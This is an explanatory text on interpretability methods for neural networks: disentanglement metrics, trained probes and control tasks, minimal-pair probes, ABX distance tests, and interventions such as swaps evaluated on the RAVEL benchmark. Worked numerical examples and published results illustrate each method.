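Islam and colleagues redrew photographs in five textures. Some pairs of images shared a shape (the same photograph in two textures), and others shared a texture (two different kinds of object in the same texture). For each kind of pair, the researchers measured how strongly each unit's responses to the two images correlated. A unit that responds to shape should respond similarly to two images with the same shape.

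Oliveira, Marques and Oliveira (2023), in *Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision*, write out how the correlations become a number of dimensions. Let ρ be the average correlation over all units. Then:

shape dimensions = N × exp(ρ_shape) / [exp(ρ_shape) + exp(ρ_texture) + exp(1)]

N is the number of units in the layer, and the last term stands for everything other than shape and texture. These are some of Islam and colleagues' estimates for a layer of 2,048 units:

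| Network | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ordinary photographs | 349 | 692 |
| ResNet-50, trained on photographs redrawn in other styles | 536 | 477 |
| BagNet-9, which sees only patches of 9 by 9 pixels | 276 | 841 |

The ranking is plausible, since a network that sees only tiny patches can't easily recognise an outline. But the numbers are not counts of units that encode shape. If the average correlations for shape and texture were both zero, the formula would still assign 434 units to each. That is more than the 349 shape units in ResNet-50, which correspond to an average correlation of about −0.06. Esser and colleagues' results have the same problem, since they assign 11 of 64 dimensions to colour in a digit classifier the researchers describe as colour-invariant.

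The method also assumes that correlation can stand in for mutual information. This is exact only if the two responses jointly follow a bell-shaped distribution, which is doubtful for units that output 0 whenever their input is negative. The method also counts as shape everything that stays the same when the texture changes, including the object's position and the layout of the background.

The estimate also depends on the choice of coordinates. For the original four drawings, it assigns 21% of the dimensions to colour and 21% to shape. After the 45-degree rotation, it assigns 41% to colour and 8% to shape, although no distance has changed. The estimate therefore can't replace a test of prominence.

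Even so, the estimates correlate with behaviour. Oliveira and colleagues applied the method to 624 networks and found a correlation of 0.66 between the balance of shape and texture dimensions and how often a network classified by shape when an image's shape and texture conflicted. Networks with more shape dimensions also had fewer texture dimensions, with a correlation of −0.91, but part of that trade-off comes from the formula, because the shares must add up to 100%.

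### How the metrics can mislead

In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) tested the metrics on artificial embeddings. They chose the attribute values and the rule that turned them into coordinates, so they knew the right score. Most of their experiments used five attributes and 1,000 samples.

When the attributes were strongly correlated, MCC reached 0.97 for embeddings that mixed them. Joshi and colleagues also proved that MCC approaches 1 as the correlation between the attributes approaches 1. For the rotated drawings, MCC is 0.63 in a balanced crossed set, but rises to 0.96 if 95% of the drawings are red circles or blue squares, in equal numbers. It rises, even though the network is the same, because a coordinate that follows colour now correlates with shape too.

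According to a caption in the paper, DCI disentanglement stays perfect when nine of ten attributes are missing from the embedding. The detailed results contradict this, showing that DCI disentanglement declines steadily while MCC stays at 1.

If only one coordinate is left and it encodes one of ten attributes, DCI disentanglement can be high or low, depending on how the program scales the importances. If the program uses the raw weights of a linear model, the weights for the nine missing attributes are close to 0, so disentanglement is close to 1. If it rescales the importances to add up to 1 for each attribute, the coordinate gets an importance of 1 for all ten, and disentanglement is 0. MCC stays at 1 because it scores only the attributes that have a coordinate to match. A better check for missing attributes is the R² of a regression that predicts the attributes from the embedding. Averaged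 over ten independent attributes, it drops to about 0.1.

Having many more coordinates than attributes causes further errors. DCI disentanglement for a mixed embedding rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 as Joshi and colleagues increased the number of coordinates from 1.5 to 10 times the number of attributes. MCC can instead be too low when several coordinates encode one attribute together, as when a network represents an angle by its sine and cosine. MCC fell from about 0.85 with two coordinates per attribute to 0.65 with ten, although the attributes could still be recovered completely. Ordinary networks have hundreds of coordinates, so both errors are likely when an experimenter tests only a few attributes.

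Finally, random numbers can score well. In one setting with half as many coordinates as samples, pure noise had an MCC of 0.83. Joshi and colleagues recommend caution whenever there is more than one coordinate for every ten samples, but by their own formula, the number of samples seems to matter more than this ratio. The formula for the noise score is roughly √(2 ln *m* / *n*), for *m* coordinates and *n* samples. With 512 coordinates, that is about 0.56 for 40 samples and 0.11 for 1,000. Running the metric on random embeddings of the same size is a simple way to find the actual noise score.

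### What a crossed set fixes

In a balanced crossed set, colour and shape are uncorrelated by design, so a correlation between them cannot produce false MCC scores. This holds only for the attributes that the experimenter crossed. If all the circles are larger than the squares, a coordinate that follows size will still correlate with shape.

A disentanglement metric can fail to reflect the loss of an attribute even when the stimuli cross the attributes. Crossing does make the loss easy to detect, because an ABX test for that attribute with the others held fixed will score about 50%.

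Too many coordinates or too few stimuli can still cause errors. Attributes without a numerical order, such as the kinds of fruit in fruit-SALAD, are also still a problem. MCC can only be computed from numbers, and numbering apples 1, bananas 2 and so on would make the result depend on that arbitrary order.

Crossing is also impossible when some attributes determine another, as the number and size of dots determine their total area. An embedding with one coordinate for number and another for dot size loses no information by omitting total area. Joshi and colleagues found that none of the metrics they tested accounts for this when the missing attribute depends on two others together. R² and DCI did account for it when the missing attribute was a function of only one other, such as the cube of that attribute. The experimenter therefore has to decide which attributes to list before calculating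 a score, and adding total area to the list can worsen the same embedding's score.

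## Comparing distance tests with trained probes

A DCI score is computed from a trained probe, and many studies just report a probe's accuracy instead. Probes and distance tests can give opposite results for the same embeddings because a distance formula fixes in advance how much each coordinate counts, while training gives the probe whatever weights best predict the attribute.

An experimenter who wants a probe for shape would:

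1. Run labelled drawings through the network and store their embeddings, without changing the network.
2. Set some of the drawings aside for testing.
3. Fit a classifier to the rest. A *linear* probe multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds up the products for each possible shape, and picks the shape with the highest total.
4. Report the share of test drawings that the probe classifies correctly, next to the share it would get by always choosing the most common shape.

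Step 2 matters because a linear probe can fit meaningless labels when there are few stimuli. If the embeddings have 512 coordinates, a probe can split up to 513 drawings into any two groups, as long as their embeddings are affinely independent.

### Directions that barely affect the distance

Suppose one of 512 coordinates encodes shape. It averages 0 for circles and 1 for squares, with a standard deviation of 0.1 within each shape. The other 511 coordinates are unrelated to shape, and each has a standard deviation of 1. A probe that thresholds the shape coordinate at 0.5 misclassifies about three drawings in ten million. An ABX test for shape with Euclidean distance scores only about 50.5%, because random differences in the other coordinates far outweigh the difference of 1 between shapes. Standardising the coordinates raises the score only to about 52%.

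A probe can read shape in this example, although the representation barely separates it. A later layer can weight the coordinates as a probe does, so it could still respond to shape very reliably.

A distance test can also succeed where a linear probe fails. For example, the red circle might be at (0, 0), the blue circle at (1, 1), the red square at (0, 1) and the blue square at (1, 0). With colour held fixed, the ABX score for shape is 100%. But no straight line separates the circles from the squares, so a linear probe classifies at most three of the four drawings correctly. A probe with a hidden layer can classify all four correctly.

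### When the probe learns the task itself

Testing on new stimuli doesn't fully solve the problem of memorisation, because new stimuli can share components with the training stimuli. For example, researchers often train probes to label words with their parts of speech. If "walk" appears in both the training and test sentences, a probe can learn from the training labels that this word is usually a verb. It then needs only the word's identity from the embedding to label it as a verb in the test sentences.

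In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this. They used ELMo, a language network from 2018, and English sentences in which every word has one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the *control task*, they replaced these with a random tag for each distinct word, so "walk" might be labelled an adjective in every sentence. They trained the same kind of probe on these labels. Because the random tags have no connection with grammar, the probe has to memorise a tag for each word.

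*Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. These are some results for ELMo's first layer:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes are about equally good at the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units is almost as good at the random task. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is therefore weaker evidence that ELMo's embeddings are organised by part of speech.

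Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's higher accuracy may come from how easily a probe can identify words there.

Control tasks are useful for pictures too. Suppose five of the ten fruits in fruit-SALAD are tropical, and a probe distinguishes them from the others with 98% accuracy. The experimenter can divide the fruits into two groups of five in 126 ways and train a probe for each division. If most of the arbitrary divisions also give about 98%, the probe is probably recognising individual fruits. Training on eight fruits and testing on the other two would check more directly for a feature that tropical fruits share.

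### Is the information ever missing?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea that a good probe should be a simple one. If the aim is to find how much information an embedding R carries about an attribute T, then any probe gives a lower bound on average:

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − cross-entropy of the probe

The cross-entropy measures how badly the probe's predicted probabilities fit the true labels. A better probe has a lower cross-entropy and so gives a tighter bound. On this view, the experimenter should use the best probe available, however complex.

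Pimentel and colleagues then show that if we achieved this aim with a perfect probe, we would learn about the stimuli but nothing about the network. If a network gives every sentence different embeddings, the embeddings determine the sentence, so they contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence itself does. The same is true of pictures, because a drawing's pixels already determine its shape, and so does any embedding that differs for every drawing.

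They also object that control tasks give each word one fixed tag, which removes the ambiguity of words like "love", which can be a noun or a verb. A lookup table that stores each word's tag solves the control task with no training, so probes that memorise poorly score higher on selectivity, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language.

Instead of using random labels, Pimentel and colleagues compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word one vector regardless of its sentence. Their probes recovered more information about parts of speech from BERT's embeddings than from fastText's in only five of eleven languages. BERT's embeddings gave a gain of 4.4% of the total uncertainty about the tags in English, and a loss of 4.2% in Turkish. Perfect probes could not recover less information from BERT than from fastText, because a BERT embedding determines which word it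 belongs to. Even the best of 50 probes therefore missed some information, and the results partly measure how easy the information is to extract. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that future work define ease of extraction properly.

*Description length* is one such definition. It is the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the embeddings. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) applies it to Hewitt and Liang's tasks. One way to calculate it is to send the labels in batches, retraining the probe after each batch to help predict the next. For 1,000 drawings, half circles and half squares, sending the labels without a probe takes 1,000 bits. If the probe becomes reliable after 20 drawings, the total is little more than 20 bits, but if it needs 500 drawings, the total is at least about 500 bits, even if its final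 accuracy is the same.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions another assumption, that success on random labels can only come from the probe. It replaces the classifier with a prompt to the language model. This method scored 74.5% on a control task, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but another experiment in the paper indicated the opposite. The paper's explanation is that the representation itself contains the identity of each word, which is what the control task requires.

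Researchers still use control tasks, usually as a baseline. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses the original design. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts it to probes that predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which holds position fixed much as a BY attribute would. All 50 probes outperform this control, by an average of 0.284 AUC in one model and 0.263 in the other.

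*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the attribute. That is reasonable if "encodes" means the attribute is easier to extract than arbitrary labels. But high selectivity doesn't show that the network worked the attribute out from context, since vectors that ignore context can also group words by part of speech.

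de Seyssel and colleagues offer ABX tests as an alternative that needs no training. As the 512-coordinate example shows, though, these tests can miss an attribute that is very easy to extract.

### Bringing colour to the front

In CLIP's embeddings, for example, some attributes are readable but not prominent. Fioresi, Caba Heilbron and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Embedding Spaces with Text-Conditioned Transformations*, trained a small network that takes the name of an attribute, such as "color", and produces a matrix W and a vector b. These turn a picture's CLIP embedding *v* into W*v* + b. CLIP itself doesn't change.

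The method was tested on Clevr-4, a set of computer-generated pictures of simple objects that vary independently in colour, count, shape and texture, with ten values each. In the retrieval test, one picture is the query, and the program ranks the others by similarity to it. Only the query's embedding is transformed. The score is mean average precision, which is 100% if all the pictures with the query's value come first and about 10% if the order is random.

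| Attribute to match | Original embedding | Transformed query |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 23.0% | 93.4% |
| Count | 13.9% | 39.3% |
| Shape | 79.5% | 99.4% |
| Texture | 19.0% | 75.9% |
| Average | 33.8% | 77.0% |

The scores for the original embedding all come from the same rankings, so they show that shape is much more prominent in CLIP than the other three attributes. Cosine similarity averaged 0.76 for pictures of the same colour and 0.72 for pictures of different colours.

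The transformation receives only the embedding, so it can't add information about colour, but it can change how much each direction contributes to the distance. For the four drawings, multiplying the first coordinate by 0.1 and the second by 10 would shrink a colour change from 3 to 0.3 and stretch a shape change from 1 to 10. In every conflict triple, the drawing with the matching shape would then be closer than the one with the matching colour.

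Fioresi and colleagues trained the transformation on pictures labelled with their colour, count, shape and texture. The 77.0% is therefore evidence that the attributes are readable, while the 33.8% describes CLIP's own distances. Some of the improvement is specific to the labelled values. When the researchers left one colour out of training and then searched for it, the score averaged 58.0%, compared with 93.9% when training included every colour. Green still reached 91.9%, but cyan rose only from 26.5% to 32.6%, perhaps because the transformation had not learned to distinguish it from blue.

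### A digit that a standard probe misses

A probe can also fail to recover an attribute that is clearly present. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Shalev Merin, 2026) demonstrates this with maths word problems. Researchers often test whether a language model works out intermediate results by training a probe on its internal state at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer. They take success as evidence that the model computed the result and failure as evidence that it did not.

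Shalev Merin tested this reasoning on something simpler, a digit in the question. Each *family* consists of ten copies of a question that differ only in the last digit of one number. The 137 families came from 77 questions. The standard probe receives the state for one prompt at a time, and its test questions come from templates it was not trained on. The minimal-pair probe is the same, except that Shalev Merin first subtracts the family's average state from each of the family's ten states. Guessing the digit would give 10% accuracy.

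| Accuracy across the states tested | Ouro-1.4B | Ouro-2.6B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal-pair probe | 92–97% | 72–92% | 75–98% | 58–99% |
| Standard probe | 15–23% | 14–17% | 12–14% | 13–27% |

The Ouro models run the same block of layers up to four times, and the Qwen models are ordinary language models.

Subtracting the family's average helps so much because it removes the effect of the rest of the question. Suppose a state is a single number, made by adding 0.1 × *d* for the digit *d* to a value between 0 and 100 that depends on the rest of the question. We can infer almost nothing about the digit from a state of 63.4. After we subtract the family's average, the state is always −0.45 for the digit 0 and 0.45 for the digit 9. In Ouro-1.4B, the spread within a family was only 5–7% of the spread between questions.

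Single-prompt probes improved with more training data but remained less accurate than the minimal-pair probe. With 45,249 training questions, the best single-prompt probe reached 31% accuracy in Ouro-2.6B and 52% in Qwen2.5-7B. Low accuracy may therefore only mean that the probe needs more examples, or that other differences between the prompts obscure the attribute. The minimal-pair probe avoids this problem, but it can't identify the digit from a new prompt alone because it needs the other versions of the same question.

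A successful probe is also ambiguous, because if it is trained to find the sum of two numbers, it may be using traces of the numbers and doing the addition itself. Shalev Merin added an irrelevant sentence about the number of benches in a park. The minimal-pair probe recovered the last digit of that number with 96–100% accuracy in Ouro-1.4B, and a colour word in the same sentence with 99–100%, so even irrelevant words leave traces at the last token.

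### Five tests for a computed value

Shalev Merin's protocol tries to rule out such explanations. Take a problem in which a child has *a* stickers, receives *b* more and uses *c* of them. The answer is *a* + *b* − *c*, and the model never writes the intermediate value *a* + *b*. The experimenter makes a crossed set of digits for the numbers, keeps the other words the same, and then:

1. Checks whether the state contains more than separate copies of *a* and *b*. A probe trained on artificial vectors that simply list the digits gives the accuracy that copies alone allow. For example, if *a* and *b* are each 0 or 1, a linear probe on separate copies can tell whether their sum is odd in at most three of the four cases.
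2. Changes the operation, so that the child loses *b* stickers instead of receiving them. A state that contains the intermediate value should now favour *a* − *b* over *a* + *b*.
3. Compares the result with artificial states that mix the numbers in general ways but contain no code for the sum or difference.
4. Ranks the candidate value against other combinations of the numbers. This step is descriptive and does not affect the verdict.
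5. Replaces the part of the state that seems to hold the value with the corresponding part from another problem, and checks whether the answer changes accordingly. Shalev Merin calls this a *clamp*. The experimenter first removes the directions that hold copies of the inputs, since these could change the answer by themselves.

The first version of step 2 compared the accuracies of probes for *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*. Shalev Merin tried this on a case where the answer was known, one token before Qwen2.5-7B wrote down an intermediate result that it nearly always got right. The test failed to detect that result. Probes for the sum and the difference were almost perfect, but so were probes for four random functions of the two numbers, with accuracies of 99–100%. If a state has a distinct code for every pair of digits, a linear probe can learn any labelling of the pairs. The random functions exposed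 this weakness in the same way as Hewitt and Liang's control task.

The second version compares shares of variance. After removing the copies, the experimenter calculates how much of the remaining variation each candidate explains. D₊ is the share for *a* + *b* minus the share for *a* − *b* in addition problems, and D₋ is the reverse in subtraction problems. Then:

I = (D₊ + D₋) / 2

A fixed preference for sums would raise D₊ and lower D₋ by the same amount, so it cancels out. The experimenter divides I by N, the average share explained by the value that each kind of problem needs. The result must be at least 0.30, because the highest result in 420 sets of artificial mixed states was 0.19. This version succeeded in two new tests with known answers and gave no false positives in 420 new artificial sets.

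In Ouro-1.4B, just before the last digit of the answer, the shares were tiny:

| Problem | Share explained by *a* + *b* | Share explained by *a* − *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| Subtraction | 0.001 | 0.008 |

D₊ is 0.002 and D₋ is 0.007, and I/N, computed from the unrounded distances, is 0.63. The state therefore follows the operation, but this doesn't prove that Ouro added *a* and *b* first. The sum *a* + *b* equals the answer plus *c*, so a state that combines the answer with a copy of *c* would look the same. Clamping *a* + *b* changed the answer in about 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for random directions and 91% for the directions that hold the answer. Shalev Merin leaves open whether the model uses the sum there.

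### A country that the model holds but does not use

In the clearest case in Shalev Merin's paper, which involves no arithmetic, Qwen2.5-7B completes sentences of the form "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is". Answering requires the country, which neither the prompt nor the answer mentions. The test covered 1,038 cities in 25 countries.

A simple readout assigned each state to the country with the nearest average state. It was 94–96% accurate at the city's name from layer 8 on, and 92–100% accurate at the last token of the prompt from layer 12 on. Because the readout relies on distance, its accuracy shows that the country is both readable and close to separated at both positions.

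Clamping the country's directions to the other country's values at the city's name changed the answer to the other country's capital in 79% of pairs, but doing so at the last token never did. In an earlier trial, even replacing the entire state at the last token had almost no effect up to layer 20. Neither a probe nor a distance test could have revealed this difference between positions.

Shalev Merin also re-examined a claim by Kudo and colleagues that language models compute intermediate results only while writing out their reasoning. When Qwen2.5-7B answered directly, a standard probe recovered the intermediate result at the last prompt token with up to 58% accuracy, against 20% for always guessing the most common value. Despite this accuracy, interventions gave little evidence that the model had already computed the result and stored it for later use. Replacing the states at all five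 positions between the relevant equation and the token before the answer produced the answer expected from a stored intermediate result in only 0.2–0.3% of pairs, whereas replacing one of the original numbers produced it in 88–90%.

These results fit the claim but don't settle it. The pairs in that test had the same answer, so the test couldn't detect an already computed answer being passed to the output. In pairs with different answers, the same replacement transferred the other problem's answer in 8% of cases. The result also comes from one model and single-digit arithmetic.

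### Pairs in which two items swap roles

A probe may succeed by elimination. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) tested whether a language model's state contains information about a path the model decides not to take. The model, Gemma-4-31B-it, was given a text description of a branching network of paths and chose between two first steps, A and B. Sion trained probes to identify the second location on the path the model did not choose.

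In the original design, only two locations were possible at that point, one on each path. A decoder that identified the location on the chosen path and then picked the other one was correct on both members of 81.8% of pairs. The probe for the unchosen location was correct on both members of 68.8% of pairs, so its success was not evidence that the state held anything specific about the unchosen path.

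Sion then built pairs of networks in which two locations on the unchosen path swap roles. In one network, the first location leads to a reward and the second to a dead end, and in the other the roles are reversed. The location names and the model's choice stay the same. A decoder that relies only on what stays the same must give the same answer for both networks, so it is right for at most one of them and its accuracy can't exceed 50%.

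The probe compares the model's state before its answer with its states at each location's name. When the names came before the lines that differ, the states at the names were identical in both networks. The probe's accuracy on the unchosen path was then 52.1%, not significantly above 50% (*p* = 0.18). The same kind of probe identified a location on the chosen path from among twelve with 88.6% accuracy, so it was not simply too weak to identify locations. When the differing lines came first, accuracy on the unchosen path rose to 70.3%. A decoder that used only the states at the names scored 44.5% in that condition, so the extra accuracy seems to depend on combining those states with the state before the answer.

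When a probe must classify both networks in a pair correctly, the chance level depends on whether its two answers are independent. Two independent guesses are both right 25% of the time, but if the probe always gives opposite answers and has no information about which network is which, both are right 50% of the time. Sion's first analysis plan used 25%, which produced a false success in every simulation with opposite answers and no real information. The corrected analysis scored each network separately against 50% and treated related pairs as a group.

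The same check works for ordinary matched stimuli, such as the two sentences about the woman, the girl and the queen that differ only in attachment site. A probe that has only learned to associate "woman" with one answer will get one of the two sentences wrong.

### Training on some contexts and testing on others

Probes and minimal pairs work well together. To test for style in fruit-SALAD, an experimenter could train a probe to distinguish watercolours from cubist pictures of eight fruits, then test it on pairs of pictures of the other two. The probe can't succeed by memorising how an apple looks in each style if it wasn't trained on pictures of apples.

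The experimenter should record two results for each pair: whether the probe classifies each picture correctly, and whether it gives the cubist picture the higher score for cubism. The four drawings show how these can differ. Suppose a probe trained on red drawings uses one coordinate, which is 0 for the red circle and 1 for the red square, with a cut-off at 0.5. These are its results for blue drawings in three different networks:

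| Blue circle | Blue square | Drawings classified correctly | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 50% | 100% |
| 0 | −1 | 50% | 0% |
| About 0 | About 0 | 50% | 50% |

Classification accuracy is no better than guessing in any of the networks. In the first network, the order within pairs shows that shape has the same effect on blue drawings as on red ones, although the blue drawings lie further along the coordinate. In the second network the effect is reversed, and in the third this coordinate contains no information about the shape of blue drawings.

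Shalev Merin's case resembles the first network, because the rest of the question moves the state much further than the digit does. In Ouro-1.4B, a minimal-pair probe trained on numbers needed to solve the problem also recovered the digit in the irrelevant sentence with 78–97% accuracy. The model therefore uses much the same code for a digit in both contexts, even though a standard probe can barely detect that code.

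An ABX test on the same held-out contexts then shows whether the attribute also affects the distances:

| Order within pairs, from the probe | ABX with other attributes held fixed | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly right | High | The attribute has a consistent direction and is separated |
| Mostly right | Near 50% | The direction is consistent, but other variation outweighs it in the distance |
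| Near 50% | High | The attribute moves the embedding by a clear amount, but in different directions in different contexts |
| Near 50% | Near 50% | The attribute is missing, or both tests are too weak to detect it |

For the last row, the experimenter should also run both tests on an attribute that is certainly present and has a similarly small effect, such as a single changed digit. If the tests miss that attribute too, their failure to detect the original one is not evidence that it is missing.

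## Testing whether the model uses an attribute it separates

A table of distances doesn't show which attributes affect a network's output. An attribute that moves the embedding far may have no effect on the output, and one that moves it only a little may still affect it. Suppose a network names the shape of each of the four drawings regardless of colour, so its output depends only on the second coordinate of the embedding. Changing the colour moves the embedding three times as far as changing the shape does, but it never changes the output.

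A model can also fail to use an attribute that is readable from its representation. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, cite a language model in which a linear probe can recover the moral framing of a text, although the framing has no measurable effect on the model's verdicts. Similarly, in Shalev Merin's sentences about cities, Qwen2.5-7B did not use the country at the last token.

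### Faint but essential

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, deliberately produced the opposite case. They gave a small network 32 binary inputs and trained it to output two independent features. The easy feature is the value of one input. The hard feature is whether the number of 1s among four other inputs is odd. The remaining 27 inputs are irrelevant. The trained network got both features right on every new example.

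They then used regression to predict the last hidden layer's activity from each feature's value, and measured how much of the layer's variance each feature explains. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later article on what this means for neuroscience, reports that the easy feature explains over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%.

We can convert these shares into distances. If a feature has two equally common values and switching between them moves the embedding by δ, the embeddings lie δ/2 on either side of the average, so the feature contributes a variance of δ²/4. A feature that contributes ten times as much variance as another therefore moves the embedding √10, or about 3.2, times as far. If the two shifts are at right angles, this is almost the geometry of the four drawings, with the easy feature as colour and the hard one as shape.

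In a conflict triple, the candidate that shares the hard feature with X would be 3.2 units from X, and the candidate that shares the easy feature would be 1 unit from X. If nothing else varied, the candidate that shares the easy feature would always be closer, even though one of the network's two outputs depends entirely on the hard feature.

About 45% of the variance comes from neither feature, and this affects whether the hard feature is separated. Suppose this variation is random and at right angles to both features. An ABX test for the hard feature, with the easy one held fixed, would then score about 90% if the variation were spread evenly over 100 dimensions, but about 66% if it were spread evenly over ten.

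Lampinen and colleagues also confirmed that the network uses both features. For each feature, they took the average hidden-layer activity with the feature present, subtracted the average with it absent, and added multiples of this difference to the hidden layer. Moving far enough along the hard feature's direction flipped the network's label for that feature on every test input, and changed the easy feature's labels only when the move was extremely large. The easy feature's direction worked the same way.

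The hard feature needed a much smaller push. The four drawings show why. If the network's cut-offs lie halfway between the two values of each attribute, changing the reported colour of the red circle takes a push of 1.5, while changing its reported shape takes only 0.5. A small disturbance can therefore change a faint attribute more easily than a strong one.

### Why the easy feature dominates

Part of the reason is the order of learning. The network learned the easy feature almost at once, and the variance due to that feature kept growing while it learned the hard one. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated.

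A network can also compute a hard feature in several ways, which produce different intermediate patterns. For example, it can compute whether exactly one of two inputs is 1 by checking for "either, but not both", or by checking for "the first without the second" and "the second without the first". The four inputs behind the hard feature have 16 possible combinations, so the researchers repeated the regression with all 16 as predictors. This change alone did not close the gap, but the gap closed when the network had also learned the hard feature first. The second regression favors the hard feature because it also counts variation among the four inputs that is unrelated to whether their sum is odd.

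Features present in 10% of the inputs also explained less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%. Some of that difference follows from how variance is calculated. A shift of δ that occurs in a proportion *p* of the inputs contributes a variance of p(1 − p)δ², which is 0.09δ² for the rare feature and 0.25δ² for the common one. If both features moved the embedding equally far, the rare one would explain only 36% as much variance. A crossed set with equal numbers of each value avoids this problem.

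In transformers, the type of network behind most language models, features that the network had to output earlier tended to account for more variance. So did features with more possible values. For example, which noun is the subject has more possible values than whether that noun is singular or plural.

One exception to the pattern concerns colour and shape. The researchers trained image networks to name the colour, shape and texture of an object. The networks learned colour most easily and shape most slowly. Colour dominated in plain convolutional networks, but shape dominated in ResNets, which have shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the layer. When each picture had three objects and some of the questions were different, colour and texture dominated over shape in both kinds of network. Two networks can therefore give opposite results on the same conflict triples even if both name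 colour and shape correctly.

Whitening would narrow such gaps, but it would also give every direction in the small network's last hidden layer equal weight, even though only two of them can affect its two outputs.

### Networks that look alike

The same bias affects representational similarity analysis, which compares the distance tables of two networks. Lampinen and colleagues compared a network trained on both features with networks trained on only one. The network trained on both looked very similar to those trained on the easy feature and very different from those trained on the hard one. Even networks trained on the same hard feature did not look particularly similar to each other. The earlier study found much the same results with cosine and Euclidean distance.

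Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, which makes it an extreme case of the gap between what a system computes and how its internal states look. A simple version encrypts the digits 2 and 3 by adding the secret numbers 4 and 7 and keeping only the last digit of each result, which gives 6 and 0. The computer adds these to get 6. Subtracting the last digit of 4 + 7, which is 1, decrypts the sum to 5. If the secret numbers are new each time, you can't learn anything about two digits from the distance between their encrypted versions. Fully homomorphic schemes can do any calculation on encrypted numbers.

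Such schemes are too slow for many practical uses, and nothing suggests that ordinary networks encrypt their embeddings. The example proves only that a system can use an attribute without separating it.

Lampinen and colleagues do not conclude that researchers should stop analysing representations. The easy feature that such analyses find affects the output, and the two kinds of network look similar because they share a computation. A feature's prominence can also influence later learning. In the 2024 study, new classifiers were trained on the hidden layer, using labels that both features predicted equally well. The classifiers relied more on the easy feature if those predictions were highly reliable. However, analysing representations is not guaranteed to find every feature that matters.

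Interventions can miss some causes of a model's output. Researchers usually choose what to change with tools that favour prominent attributes, so they may never test a faint one. A strong intervention can also overwhelm other mechanisms that normally contribute to the output, which makes one cause look like the only one.

### Swapping, removing and reversing

An intervention on an attribute needs a direction for it. The simplest choice is the average difference between the embeddings in many minimal pairs. The experimenter then tests the direction on other stimuli:

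1. Choose a base input and a source input that differ in the target attribute and in at least one other.
2. Run both through the network and record their states at the chosen layer and position.
3. Run the base input again, replacing its component along the direction with the source's component.
4. Check that the output for the target attribute now matches the source.
5. Check that the outputs for the other attributes still match the base.
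6. Repeat with random directions and with the whole state, for comparison.

Step 5 is informative because the two inputs in step 1 differ in more than shape. If they differed only in shape, copying the whole state would pass both checks, because it would change nothing else.

For a direction *d* of length 1, the swap in step 3 is:

new state = base + [d · (source − base)] d

Instead of swapping, the experimenter can *remove* the direction, so that its component no longer varies between inputs, or *reverse* it, so that a high value becomes a low one. These are the results when the base is the blue square at (3, 1) and the source is the red circle at (0, 0), with cut-offs at 1.5 for colour and 0.5 for shape:

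| Intervention | New embedding | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Swap along (0, 1), the shape direction | (3, 0) | Blue circle |
| Swap along the diagonal (0.71, 0.71) | (1, −1) | Red circle |
| Set the shape component to its average | (3, 0.5) | Blue, shape undecided |
| Set the shape component to zero | (3, 0) | Blue circle |
| Reverse the shape component around its average | (3, 0) | Blue circle |

The diagonal swap changes the shape as intended but also changes the colour, so it fails step 5. Setting the shape component to zero does not remove shape in this network, because zero is the value for a circle. Setting it to the average treats circles and squares alike.

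### RAVEL

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) turned this procedure into a benchmark for methods for finding attributes in language models. It covers five kinds of things, such as cities and occupations. Each city has six attributes, including its country, continent and language.

In one example, the base prompt is "Paris is in the continent of" and the source prompt is "Tokyo is a large city". Replacing the base prompt's continent component with the source prompt's should change the model's answer to "Asia". If the base prompt is instead about the language people in Paris speak, the model should still answer "French" after the same swap. The Cause score is the share of tests in which the answer about the swapped attribute changes correctly, the Iso score is the share in which the answer about another attribute stays the same, and the Disentangle score is the average of the two.

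The researchers tested Llama2-7B, a language model with 32 layers, at the last token of each name. These are some of the Disentangle scores, using each method's best layer:

| What the method swaps | New names | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Features from a sparse autoencoder | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| A subspace trained to change the target answer (DAS) | 56.5% | 57.3% |
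| A subspace also trained to preserve the other answers (MDAS) | 60.1% | 65.6% |

A sparse autoencoder represents a state as a combination of a few active features from a large set. Distributed alignment search (DAS) adjusts a set of directions until swapping the values along them produces the desired answers.

If the model answers the original prompts correctly, leaving its state alone gives an Iso score of 100% and a Cause score near 0%, for an average of about 50%. This baseline makes the scores in the table look less impressive, and the first two methods fall below it. An experimenter should therefore report Cause and Iso separately.

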